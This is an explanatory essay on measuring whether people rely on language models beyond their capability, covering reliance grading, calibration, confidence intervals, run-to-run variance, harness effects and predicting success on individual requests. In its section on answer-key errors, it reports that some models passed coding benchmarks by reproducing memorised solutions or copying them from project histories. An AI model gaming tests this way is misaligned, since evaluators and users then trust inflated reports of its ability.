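# Measuring whether users rely on language models beyond their capability

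## What it means to rely on a model beyond its capability

Overreliance on a language model means using its output on tasks where the model fails too often to be trusted. Language models are the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, and they write text on almost any subject in response to a request. Researchers were already studying overreliance in the 1990s, in people who worked with autopilots and other automatic machinery.

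Suppose a lawyer asks a model to turn rough notes into a letter, and then to list earlier court decisions that support her argument. The model gets, say, 98 of every 100 such letters right, but only 60 of every 100 such lists. Both answers arrive in seconds and sound equally confident, and she uses both without checking. In a similar case in 2023, lawyers filed a court brief citing six decisions that a model had made up. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists this incident among the harms of overreliance.

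The prose of an answer gives a user little help in judging whether it is right. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu), a review of about 50 papers, reports that people often treat the fluency, length and speed of an output as signs of its accuracy. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested length directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 179 people answers from three models, with explanations of different lengths, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at picking out the right ones.

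The lawyer's two jobs differ in the model's reliability, which is the probability that a given model, in a given set-up, succeeds on a task drawn from a stated kind. If she requires at least 90% reliability before she will use an answer unchecked, letters fall inside the model's capability boundary and lists of decisions fall outside it. Lowering the requirement to 50% moves the boundary so that both jobs fall inside it.

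### Trust and reliance

The vocabulary for describing reliance comes from research on automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two opposite failures: misuse, which is overreliance on automation, and disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is a well-known case of misuse. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

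In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See described both cases and attributed such failures in part to a mismatch between trust and capability. People tend to misuse a machine when they trust it more than its capability merits, and tend not to use it when they trust it too little. On this view, the goal of good design is to match trust to what the machine can do, which may mean lowering trust.

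Lee and See also stressed that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior", a distinction that matters a great deal for measurement. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Beliefs about the machine shape that attitude, and the attitude shapes what a person intends to do, but the person acts on the intention only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system they have little trust in.

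A questionnaire about trust cannot establish overreliance, so an evaluator needs a record of what people did. Evaluators usually record acceptance, meaning that the user adopts an output wholly or in part. The lawyer accepted both answers without trying to verify them. If she had looked up every decision before filing, she would have done little wrong by using the same 60% model for the same task.

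### Two tests that can disagree

Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as relying on language models "beyond their warranted capabilities", either by accepting incorrect outputs or by delegating decisions inappropriately. The definition is sensible but combines two tests. The first is whether a particular answer was wrong, and the second is whether the model was a poor choice for that kind of task, regardless of whether its answer was right.

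*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) names the two tests outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate when a person accepts a correct recommendation or rejects an incorrect one. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate when a person accepts recommendations from an AI they can expect to outperform them and rejects those from an AI they can expect to do worse.

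Suppose the lawyer makes 100 requests of each kind and accepts all 200 answers unchecked. Working alone, she would get either job right 90% of the time. The two tests then sort her acceptances like this:

| | Answer was right | Answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Letters (model 98% reliable) | 98: no overreliance on either test | 2: overreliance by outcome only |
| Lists of decisions (model 60% reliable) | 60: overreliance by strategy only | 40: overreliance on both tests |

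Graded by outcome, she overrelied 42 times. Graded by strategy, she overrelied 100 times. Only 40 acts appear in both counts.

Fok and Weld think that outcome grading is the wrong test. Nobody can apply it until the outcome is known, and it then counts bad luck as a mistake, even though a patient who goes to the best doctor in the world and fares badly was not wrong to go. It can also grade identical decisions differently. Suppose two loan applications have exactly the same features, and the AI rates both as unlikely to default. If one borrower repays and the other does not, relying on the AI is graded as appropriate in the first case and inappropriate in the second, though no one could have told the cases apart. In their most extreme example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. An unsure person should obviously follow the AI, but outcome grading counts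 doing so as a mistake on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

These are good objections, but strategy grading also has a gap. The lawyer passes if she approves every letter without checking it, including one addressed to the wrong client, which a glance would have caught. Raees and Papangelis similarly argue that someone who follows a highly accurate system on every decision may do well, but is merely complying and has exercised no judgement about the advice. Fok and Weld themselves concede that a person who defers purely on the AI's past record can never make the pair more accurate than the AI alone.

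Outcome grading needs only an answer key, whereas strategy grading needs an estimate of how well the model performs on each kind of task, and often of how well the user would perform without it. Passi and colleagues report that most studies grade by outcome, probably in part for this reason. They themselves favour strategy grading for generative systems, whose outputs may be partly right or have no answer key. Even so, the summary at the start of their review describes appropriate reliance in terms of outcomes, as accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones.

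Strategy grading is the closer fit for judging whether people rely on a model beyond its capability, because capability applies to a kind of task and a single wrong answer is little evidence of it. But it must also account for whether people check the output. When Ibrahim and colleagues sorted 1,339 reported AI incidents, they had three language models label as overreliance the cases in which people relied on an AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. The label did not depend on whether the output was wrong. Overreliance in the broad sense is therefore accepting more, or checking less, than the model's reliability on the task warrants. Underreliance is rejecting, or needlessly checking, output that its reliability would have justified accepting.

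### Three quantities, and why one average will not do

Applying that definition requires three things: the model's reliability on a kind of task, the user's acceptance of its output on that task, and a standard for how much acceptance a given level of reliability warrants. Many results provide only one of these. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), for example, simulated delegated work in 52 professional domains and found that even frontier models corrupted an average of 25% of document content over long workflows. That finding about the models is alarming, but it doesn't show how many real users would have passed on the damaged documents without reading them.

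The standard is the easiest of the three to forget, but the same data can support opposite verdicts under different standards, as experiments by Steyvers and colleagues show. Participants saw a model's answer to a multiple-choice question before giving their own. The models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 (both long superseded), were right about half the time, and participants' answers matched theirs in 82% of cases. On the outcome test, a great many of those matches count as overreliance because the model was wrong. But few participants had any expertise in the subjects, and when they departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. If the standard is to follow whichever party is likelier to be right, they had little reason to depart from the model more often. A standard of not acting on an answer that is as likely wrong as right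 would have required them to check almost every answer before accepting it.

A single accuracy figure is a poor guide to a model's reliability because it depends on the mix of tasks. The lawyer's model is right 94.2% of the time overall if 90% of her requests are letters, but the same model is right only 63.8% of the time if 90% are lists of decisions. Test results also depend on which questions are chosen. Steyvers and colleagues chose their 350 exam questions to spread each model's confidence across a wide range, so the accuracies of 55% and 50% that they report for the two models depend on that selection.

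An average can also hide reliance on the model for the wrong tasks. Suppose two lawyers each request 100 letters and 100 lists, and the model is right on 79% of the 200 answers. Each lawyer accepts 158 answers, also 79%. One accepts all the letters and 58 lists chosen at random, and ends up with about 25 wrong answers. The other accepts all the lists and 58 letters chosen at random, and ends up with about 41. Comparing overall acceptance with overall accuracy would not distinguish the two lawyers.

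The second lawyer's trust lacks what Lee and See called high functional specificity. Trust has high functional specificity when it reflects the capabilities of particular functions, and low functional specificity when it reflects the system as a whole. Low specificity is especially harmful with a general-purpose model, because people use the same chat window for tasks the model can do and tasks it can't.

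It is harder to decide how finely to divide the tasks. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can err on snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers override it there. "Photographs" would be too broad a kind of task for judging those photographers, and "landscapes" might also be too broad. If the evaluator keeps dividing, each kind eventually contains only a single request. The evaluator then needs a probability that one particular answer is right, and a way to judge how good such probabilities are.

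### Calibration and discrimination

Probabilities of this sort can be good in two separate respects. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the answers given 80% confidence, 80% are right. (Lee and See use the same word more loosely, for the match between a person's trust and a machine's capability.) A common summary of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, the evaluator sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin $B_m$ between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

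$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,conf(B_m) - acc(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives ten answers with 90% confidence and gets seven right, then gives ten more with 50% confidence and gets five right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.1, where 0 is perfect calibration.

A low ECE doesn't mean that a model's confidence scores help users decide which answers to accept. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) describes a model that is right 60% of the time and gets a confidence score of 0.6 on every answer. These scores are perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

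The constant score of 0.6 lacks discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three right answers have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.5. The right answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A constant score has an AUC of 0.5, the same as chance, and a perfect AUC is 1.

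Intermediate AUCs are easy to overrate. Yona and colleagues find that published AUCs for models' confidence on realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUC of 0.71. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers meant also withholding 52% of the correct ones. At an AUC of 0.85, the loss was still about 28%.

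The same measure, AUC, works for people if they state how likely they think an answer is to be right. Steyvers and colleagues compared users' confidence in models' answers with the models' internal confidence, which users never saw. The models' confidence had AUCs between 0.75 and 0.78. Users who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60, only a little better than guessing.

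## Estimating how often a model succeeds on a kind of task

The lawyer example assumed that the model's success rate was 98% for letters and 60% for lists of decisions. In practice, an evaluator has to estimate these rates. The evaluator first defines the kind of task, collects requests like the ones users send, and fixes the model version, prompt and tools. They then run each request several times, grade the outputs, and report the success rate with an uncertainty interval. A mistake at any of these steps also affects the judgment about the user. If a flawed test gave a success rate of 95% for the lists, the lawyer who accepts them unchecked would appear to be relying on the model sensibly.

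### Choosing the requests

The easiest way to get requests is to use a published benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks with a way of marking them. As Samani and Atkeson (2026) point out in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, a test estimates reliability only for inputs like those it contains, so a benchmark's results apply to the lawyer only if its tasks resemble hers.

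Benchmark tasks are often tidier than real ones. The tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series of measurements by the research organisation METR, are self-contained and precisely specified, and software can mark them. Most real work draws on earlier conversations or familiarity with a project. METR reports that AI agents (models that use tools and take many steps on their own) did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR scored their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. A benchmark score can therefore overstate how reliably a model does the same job in everyday use.

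A random sample from a log of users' requests avoids much of this problem, although someone must work out the right answers. A log is also biased, because it holds only what people chose to ask. If lawyers have stopped asking for lists of decisions, the log will contain few such requests.

### How large a sample

Suppose the evaluator draws 100 requests for lists and finds 90 of the answers right. The textbook 95% interval for a success rate $\hat p$ from $n$ trials is $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, which gives 84% to 96%. This formula fails badly when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If the model gets 20 out of 20 right, the interval has zero width, even though 20 trials can't prove that the model is perfect.

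Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the textbook interval on simulated results where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval:

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

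For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%, which is much more believable. For a success rate of 90%, it narrows slowly as the sample grows:

| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

A score of 90 out of 100 thus does not establish that the lists meet the lawyer's requirement of 90%. Stricter requirements take more trials to verify. A model with 99% reliability completes $n$ independent trials without a failure with probability $0.99^n$, which falls below 5% at $n = 299$. An evaluator who wants to claim at least 99% reliability with 95% confidence therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure, or 473 trials if one fails. Claiming at least 90% reliability with the same confidence takes only 29 straight successes.

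These calculations assume that the requests are independent, but Miller (2024) warns in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that test questions often come in groups. Suppose the 100 requests come from 20 court cases, five from each, and the model always gets either all five right or all five wrong. The evaluator then has only 20 independent observations, so the interval is the one in the top row of the table. Real groups are rarely so uniform, but on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the groups tripled the standard error.

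### Running each request more than once

A model can succeed at a request and then fail at the same request a minute later. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. Results vary partly because language models normally generate each word with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. In practice, setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the randomness, although in theory it should.

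Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of the 500 software problems in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. They tried twelve combinations of model, software and temperature. For a given combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the runs at temperature zero were no steadier than the others. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get a steadier score, because that changes the behaviour the evaluator set out to measure.

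To separate luck from ability, Bjarnason and colleagues also computed how often an agent succeeds every time it tries. If an agent solves task $i$ in $c_i$ of $m$ runs, the chance that $k$ runs picked from those $m$ all succeeded, averaged over $N$ tasks, is

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \binom{c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}$$

One of the agents solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. Seeing this agent solve a problem once is therefore weak evidence that it would solve the same problem again.

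A model's overall score can stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary from run to run. *AgentLens* (2026) describes five runs of a mid-range model, GLM-5.1, on 32 coding scenarios. The overall score hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a scale of 0 to 100, but the model passed only 15 scenarios in all five runs, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five repeats, but only 12 of those every time.

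Some newer systems are much more consistent, at least on some tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) includes five runs of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on 50 computer-use tasks. The model solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs, and the remaining six in none.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for this steadiness, called outcome consistency. If $\hat p_t$ is the success rate on task $t$, the score is the average of $(2\hat p_t - 1)^2$ over all tasks. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Astra scores about 0.97. The score is designed not to measure accuracy, so an agent that failed every task every time would score 1. The paper defines reliability more broadly, to include robustness to small changes and the ability to anticipate failure. Rabanser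 and colleagues tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability in this sense only slightly. Astra's steadiness on 50 computer tasks doesn't overturn that finding, but it suggests that evaluators should not assume new models are as inconsistent as older ones.

Repeating requests is no substitute for collecting more of them. Miller splits the variance of an average score into a part that comes from which questions were in the sample and a part that comes from the model's randomness on each question. With $n$ questions and $K$ runs of each, the variance is

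$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + E[\sigma^2]/K}{n}$$

where $x$ is the model's true success rate on a question and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of its score on that question from run to run. More repeats shrink only the second term. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first term is 1/12 and the second is 1/6 for a single run. Four runs per question then halve the variance, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. An evaluator who can afford 400 runs would get half the variance from 400 different requests as from 100 requests run four times each. The repeats are still worth some of the budget, because they show what kind of failure the evaluator is dealing with.

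### Choosing the kind of task

The evaluator must also decide what counts as one kind of task, because an average can mislead here, as it did for the lawyer's letters and lists. If a model is 99% reliable on 80 requests and 54% reliable on another 20, its average over all 100 is 90%, which doesn't describe either group.

Scoring the two groups separately avoids an average that hides the difference between them, but leaves a smaller sample in each. If the model gets 79 of the 80 large-group tasks right and 11 of the 20 small-group tasks, the Wilson intervals are 93% to almost 100% for the large group and 34% to 74% for the small one. The evaluator has good evidence that the model's success rate on the small group is below 90%, but can't tell whether it succeeds more often than it fails. Bowyer and colleagues similarly argue that a large benchmark made up of small sub-tasks has to be analysed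 as a collection of small samples, each with its own interval.

Running each request several times helps an evaluator judge whether to split a category further. A model that fails 10% of its attempts might fail every request one time in ten, in which case no division by subject or difficulty will separate safe requests from unsafe ones. Or it might always fail on one request in ten and always succeed on the rest, in which case a better category might isolate the failures. Astra's results on the 50 computer tasks are close to the second case. It never solved six of the tasks and succeeded in 218 of 220 attempts at the other 44, for an average success rate of 87.2%.

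Users can act on a category only if it has a feature they can recognise before knowing whether the answer is right, such as a request for citations. The evaluator should also choose the categories before looking at the results, or test them on fresh requests, because anyone who searches through enough features will find one that a group of failures shares by chance.

Difficulty, as people perceive it, is an imperfect guide to how often a model will succeed. METR found that GPT-5 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take an expert around two hours. Among tasks of roughly that length, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) raise the same problem in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, using a mathematics benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1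 averaged 79.8%. That average is a poor guide to the model's chances on any one problem, even one known to be easy, and to its performance on other mathematics benchmarks. They favour assessors, which predict success on each request separately.

### Choosing the success bar

METR's time horizons show how much a model's measured capability limit can depend on the success rate the evaluator requires. METR times human experts on software tasks, runs an AI agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time an expert needs. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths, measured in expert time, at which the curve predicts those chances of success.

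For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The model's 80% horizon was only 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). A software task that takes an expert eight hours is therefore within the model's capability if the required success rate is 50%, but well beyond it if the required rate is 80%.

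Few people would accept work unchecked from a system that fails one time in five, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If the odds of success fall by the same factor each time the length of a task doubles, the two horizons for Mythos Preview imply a 99% horizon of about four minutes at most. This rough estimate extrapolates far beyond the two figures and could easily be wrong by a large factor. Still, someone who hears that a model can handle 16-hour tasks could badly misjudge which tasks it can do reliably.

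### Fixing the set-up

A model's success rate also depends on its harness, the software that passes it information, stores its notes and carries out its actions. In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

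The lower-scoring harness, Standard, carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. The other, Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations. The two best scores came from different settings for how much reasoning the model does, but the gap remains when the setting is the same. At "high", the model scored 54.8% with Standard and 99.9% with Provider Adapter. Its lowest score with Provider Adapter at any setting was 96.7%.

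OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) again describes settings that retain reasoning and compress conversations. On one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's harness.

Comparisons between models go wrong when people overlook the harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra's best was 62.7%.

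Astra's reliability depends on the set-up in which it is tested. The Standard harness suits ARC Prize's purpose, which is to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, but an evaluator who studies reliance should test the set-up that users have. In an example from Samani and Atkeson, GPT-4 planned how to rearrange a set of blocks, and its first plans were valid for 40 of 100 problems. When a separate program checked each plan and sent faulty ones back for revision, 88 of the final plans were valid. If users see only the final plans, the evaluator should judge their reliance against the 88% figure. If the program stops working, or if users work with GPT-4 directly, the correct figure is 40%.

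The wording of a request is also part of the set-up. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites earlier findings of gaps as large as 76 percentage points between prompts that differed in formatting but not in meaning. These findings come from older models, and the marking may have exaggerated them. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and found that much of the variation came from rigid marking, which rejected correct answers that used unexpected words. The variation shrank substantially when another language model judged the answers by their meaning, although such judges also make errors, which matter most for open-ended answers.

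Sensitivity to wording may be a smaller problem than it once seemed, but a test with one carefully written prompt doesn't measure it. *The Wording Effect* (2026) notes that standard benchmarks report a single accuracy figure based on one phrasing. The simplest remedy is to keep users' own wordings, including typos, so that the average reflects them. If those aren't available, evaluators can use paraphrases. *Brittlebench* (2026) mentions a proposal to report the worst result across paraphrases as a lower bound on capability. This figure is a useful warning for people who phrase things unusually, but it would understate the model's reliability for most users.

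*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) examines whether ambiguous instructions are one reason agents succeed in some runs and fail in others. An evaluator could rewrite the instructions to remove the ambiguity, but the test would then measure reliability on clearer requests than users send.

### Errors in the answer key

The estimate also depends on marking the model's work correctly. Coding benchmarks mark work with automatic tests, and two OpenAI audits in 2026 found that many of those tests were faulty.

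The first audit concerned SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark that Bjarnason and colleagues used. Experienced engineers reviewed 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the reviewed problems had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. In one case, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a model could fix the fault correctly and still fail.

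That percentage amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved all the problems except these would have scored about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so flaws in the benchmark may explain many of the leading models' apparent failures.

Other faults pushed scores up. Every leading model that OpenAI probed could reproduce an original solution or specific details of some problems, a sign that it had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them used knowledge of changes the developers later made to the software.

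OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. AI-assisted reviewers counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. Some tests rejected correct work, and others were so incomplete that unfinished work could pass. OpenAI is not a neutral judge, because its own models compete on these benchmarks, but *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an outside audit that also found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable.

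The highest score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, even if it solved every sound task. Some of those passes could be due to incomplete tests and others to cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

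A larger sample does not correct errors in the answer key, and a confidence interval does not account for them. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, but 5% of the tasks have keys that reject every correct answer. The model will score about 90%. With 1,000 tasks, the interval around that score is 88% to 92%, which excludes the true 95%. To support a claim of 99% reliability, the key must be wrong on far fewer than 1% of tasks. The evaluator should also check a sample of the answers marked right, because an audit limited to failures, as OpenAI's first one largely was, will miss most of the tests that are too lenient.

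### When the model changes

An estimate applies to one version of a model, and versions change quickly. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even with the benchmark's faults, a rise that large makes an old estimate a poor guide to a new model. Users who learned their habits on the old version may keep checking work that no longer needs it. A new version can also get worse at a particular kind of task while its overall score improves, and users who keep their old habits will then rely on it too much for that task.

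The evaluator therefore needs to keep a set of requests and rerun it whenever the model, prompt or tools change. Detecting small changes takes many requests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 85%, an evaluator needs about 680 requests for each version if the two samples are separate. Running the same requests on both versions and comparing the results one by one takes fewer, because the versions tend to fail on the same requests. By Miller's formula for such paired comparisons, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores halves the variance of the difference, so about 340 requests would be enough.

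## Predicting whether a model will succeed on one request

To judge whether a lawyer should accept a model's list of court decisions unchecked, an evaluator needs the probability that the model succeeds on her particular request. A 60% success rate across such lists is of little help, because the model might almost always succeed on a much-cited point of contract law and almost always fail on an obscure point of shipping law.

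One way to estimate that probability is to repeat the request and mark the answers. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) does this for maths problems, with five responses to each problem in each language. Five responses allow only six possible estimates, from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 points. Marking them also requires an answer key, which a user with a new request doesn't have. The estimate can instead come from an assessor, a separate predictor applied to the request before the model answers, or from the model's own confidence.

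### Assessors and demand scales

An assessor predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly, based on a description of the question. The evaluator runs the model on many questions, marks the answers, and trains the assessor on the results.

Zhou and colleagues describe questions by what they demand of whoever answers them. They wrote rubrics for 18 scales that run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how much material it contains. For example, a puzzle that asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number, from 0 to 100, measures how hard it is to guess the answer, so multiple-choice questions get lower values than open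 ones.

A language model applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the questions and trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) for each model. Each tree applies a series of tests to the 19 numbers, such as whether the demand for logical reasoning exceeds 3. The forest combines the trees' results into a probability that the model will succeed.

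For comparison, they trained two assessors on the text of the questions: another random forest, which used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words), and a fine-tuned small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. They tested all three assessors on new questions from familiar tasks, then on tasks and whole benchmarks that they had kept out of training. The table gives AUCs, with expected calibration errors in brackets. The averages give more weight to more accurate models.

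| | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand scales, GPT-4o | 0.88 (0.01) | 0.85 (0.02) | 0.83 (0.06) |
| Demand scales, LLaMA-3.1-405B | 0.87 (0.01) | 0.84 (0.02) | 0.82 (0.04) |
| Demand scales, OpenAI o1 | 0.85 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.71 (0.02) |
| Demand scales, average of 15 models | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
| Fine-tuned language model, average | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |
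| Word embeddings, average | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model discriminates as well as the demand scales, but it took 300 hours of computing to train for each model assessed. The random forest that uses the demand scales took four seconds, not counting the work of rating the questions. The differences are larger on new benchmarks. The AUC of the word-embedding assessor for GPT-4o fell from 0.85 to 0.40, which is worse than chance, meaning that it usually gave a higher score to a question GPT-4o got wrong than to one it got right. Testing the assessor only on familiar tasks would not have revealed this failure.

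Predictions from the demand scales worsen less on new material, but they are much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones for reasoning models such as o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues say predictions worsen on new material partly because their training questions have gaps, including too few very hard questions. All 15 models are now old, and even fewer of the questions would presumably be hard for newer ones.

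These AUCs may also overstate how well the assessors separate questions within a single task. Suppose the lawyer requests 100 letters and 100 lists, and an assessor gives every letter a score of 0.98 and every list a score of 0.6. Its AUC across all 200 requests is 0.79, but its scores don't help the lawyer decide which lists to trust. The 63 tasks vary greatly in difficulty, so an assessor can get a fairly high AUC across all of them just by identifying the task.

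### Scoring a model together with its assessor

A model that always fails is the easiest to predict, so an assessor's accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model is useful. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each model and its assessor as a pair, by the share of requests they can handle while keeping errors below a chosen limit.

Suppose an assessor sorts 100 requests for lists into three groups:

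| Assessor's rating | Requests | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | 40 | 38 |
| Medium | 30 | 16 |
| Low | 30 | 6 |

If the lawyer uses the model for every request, 40% of its answers are wrong. Leaving out the low group lowers the error rate to 23%, and keeping only the high group lowers it to 5%. An accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy on the remaining requests against the share left out. The predictably valid region is the share of requests that remains at a given error limit. At a limit of 5%, the lawyer keeps 40% of her requests and loses 22 of the 60 right answers.

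Suppose a second model gets 70 of the 100 lists right, but its assessor gives every request the same rating. The ratings don't distinguish correct lists from incorrect ones, so this model has no predictably valid region at a limit of 5%. The lawyer would do better with the first model, even though it is less accurate.

Pacchiardi and colleagues paired 41 models with 12 simple text-based assessors trained on part of the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU-Pro. On the rest of that benchmark, most assessors performed close to chance, and only a few had AUCs near 0.7. The best model was right 75% of the time. Many of the best pairs had a large valid region at an error limit of 20%, but these regions shrank sharply at 10% and almost disappeared below 5%. They were even smaller on a second benchmark that the assessors had not seen in training.

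PredictaBoard doesn't let assessors see the model's answers. This avoids running the model on requests that will probably fail and prevents persuasive wrong answers from misleading the assessor, but the assessor also can't use any evidence the answers contain.

### Adding tendencies to demands

A model may be able to do a task but still fail because of a behavioural tendency, such as a habit of guessing. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call these tendencies propensities and add them to the demand scales. More ability never makes success less likely, but too much or too little of a propensity can.

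Suppose a model has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. An overly cautious model takes the $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Success therefore depends on whether the model's risk aversion, $\theta$, falls inside a band with limits $b_l$ and $b_u$:

$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma\bigl(a(\theta - b_l)\bigr)\,\sigma\bigl(a(b_u - \theta)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

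Here $a$ sets how steeply the probability of success falls at the edges of the band, and $A$ scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle. At either edge, after an adjustment for narrow bands, the probability is about 50%. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula reduces to the usual curve for an ability.

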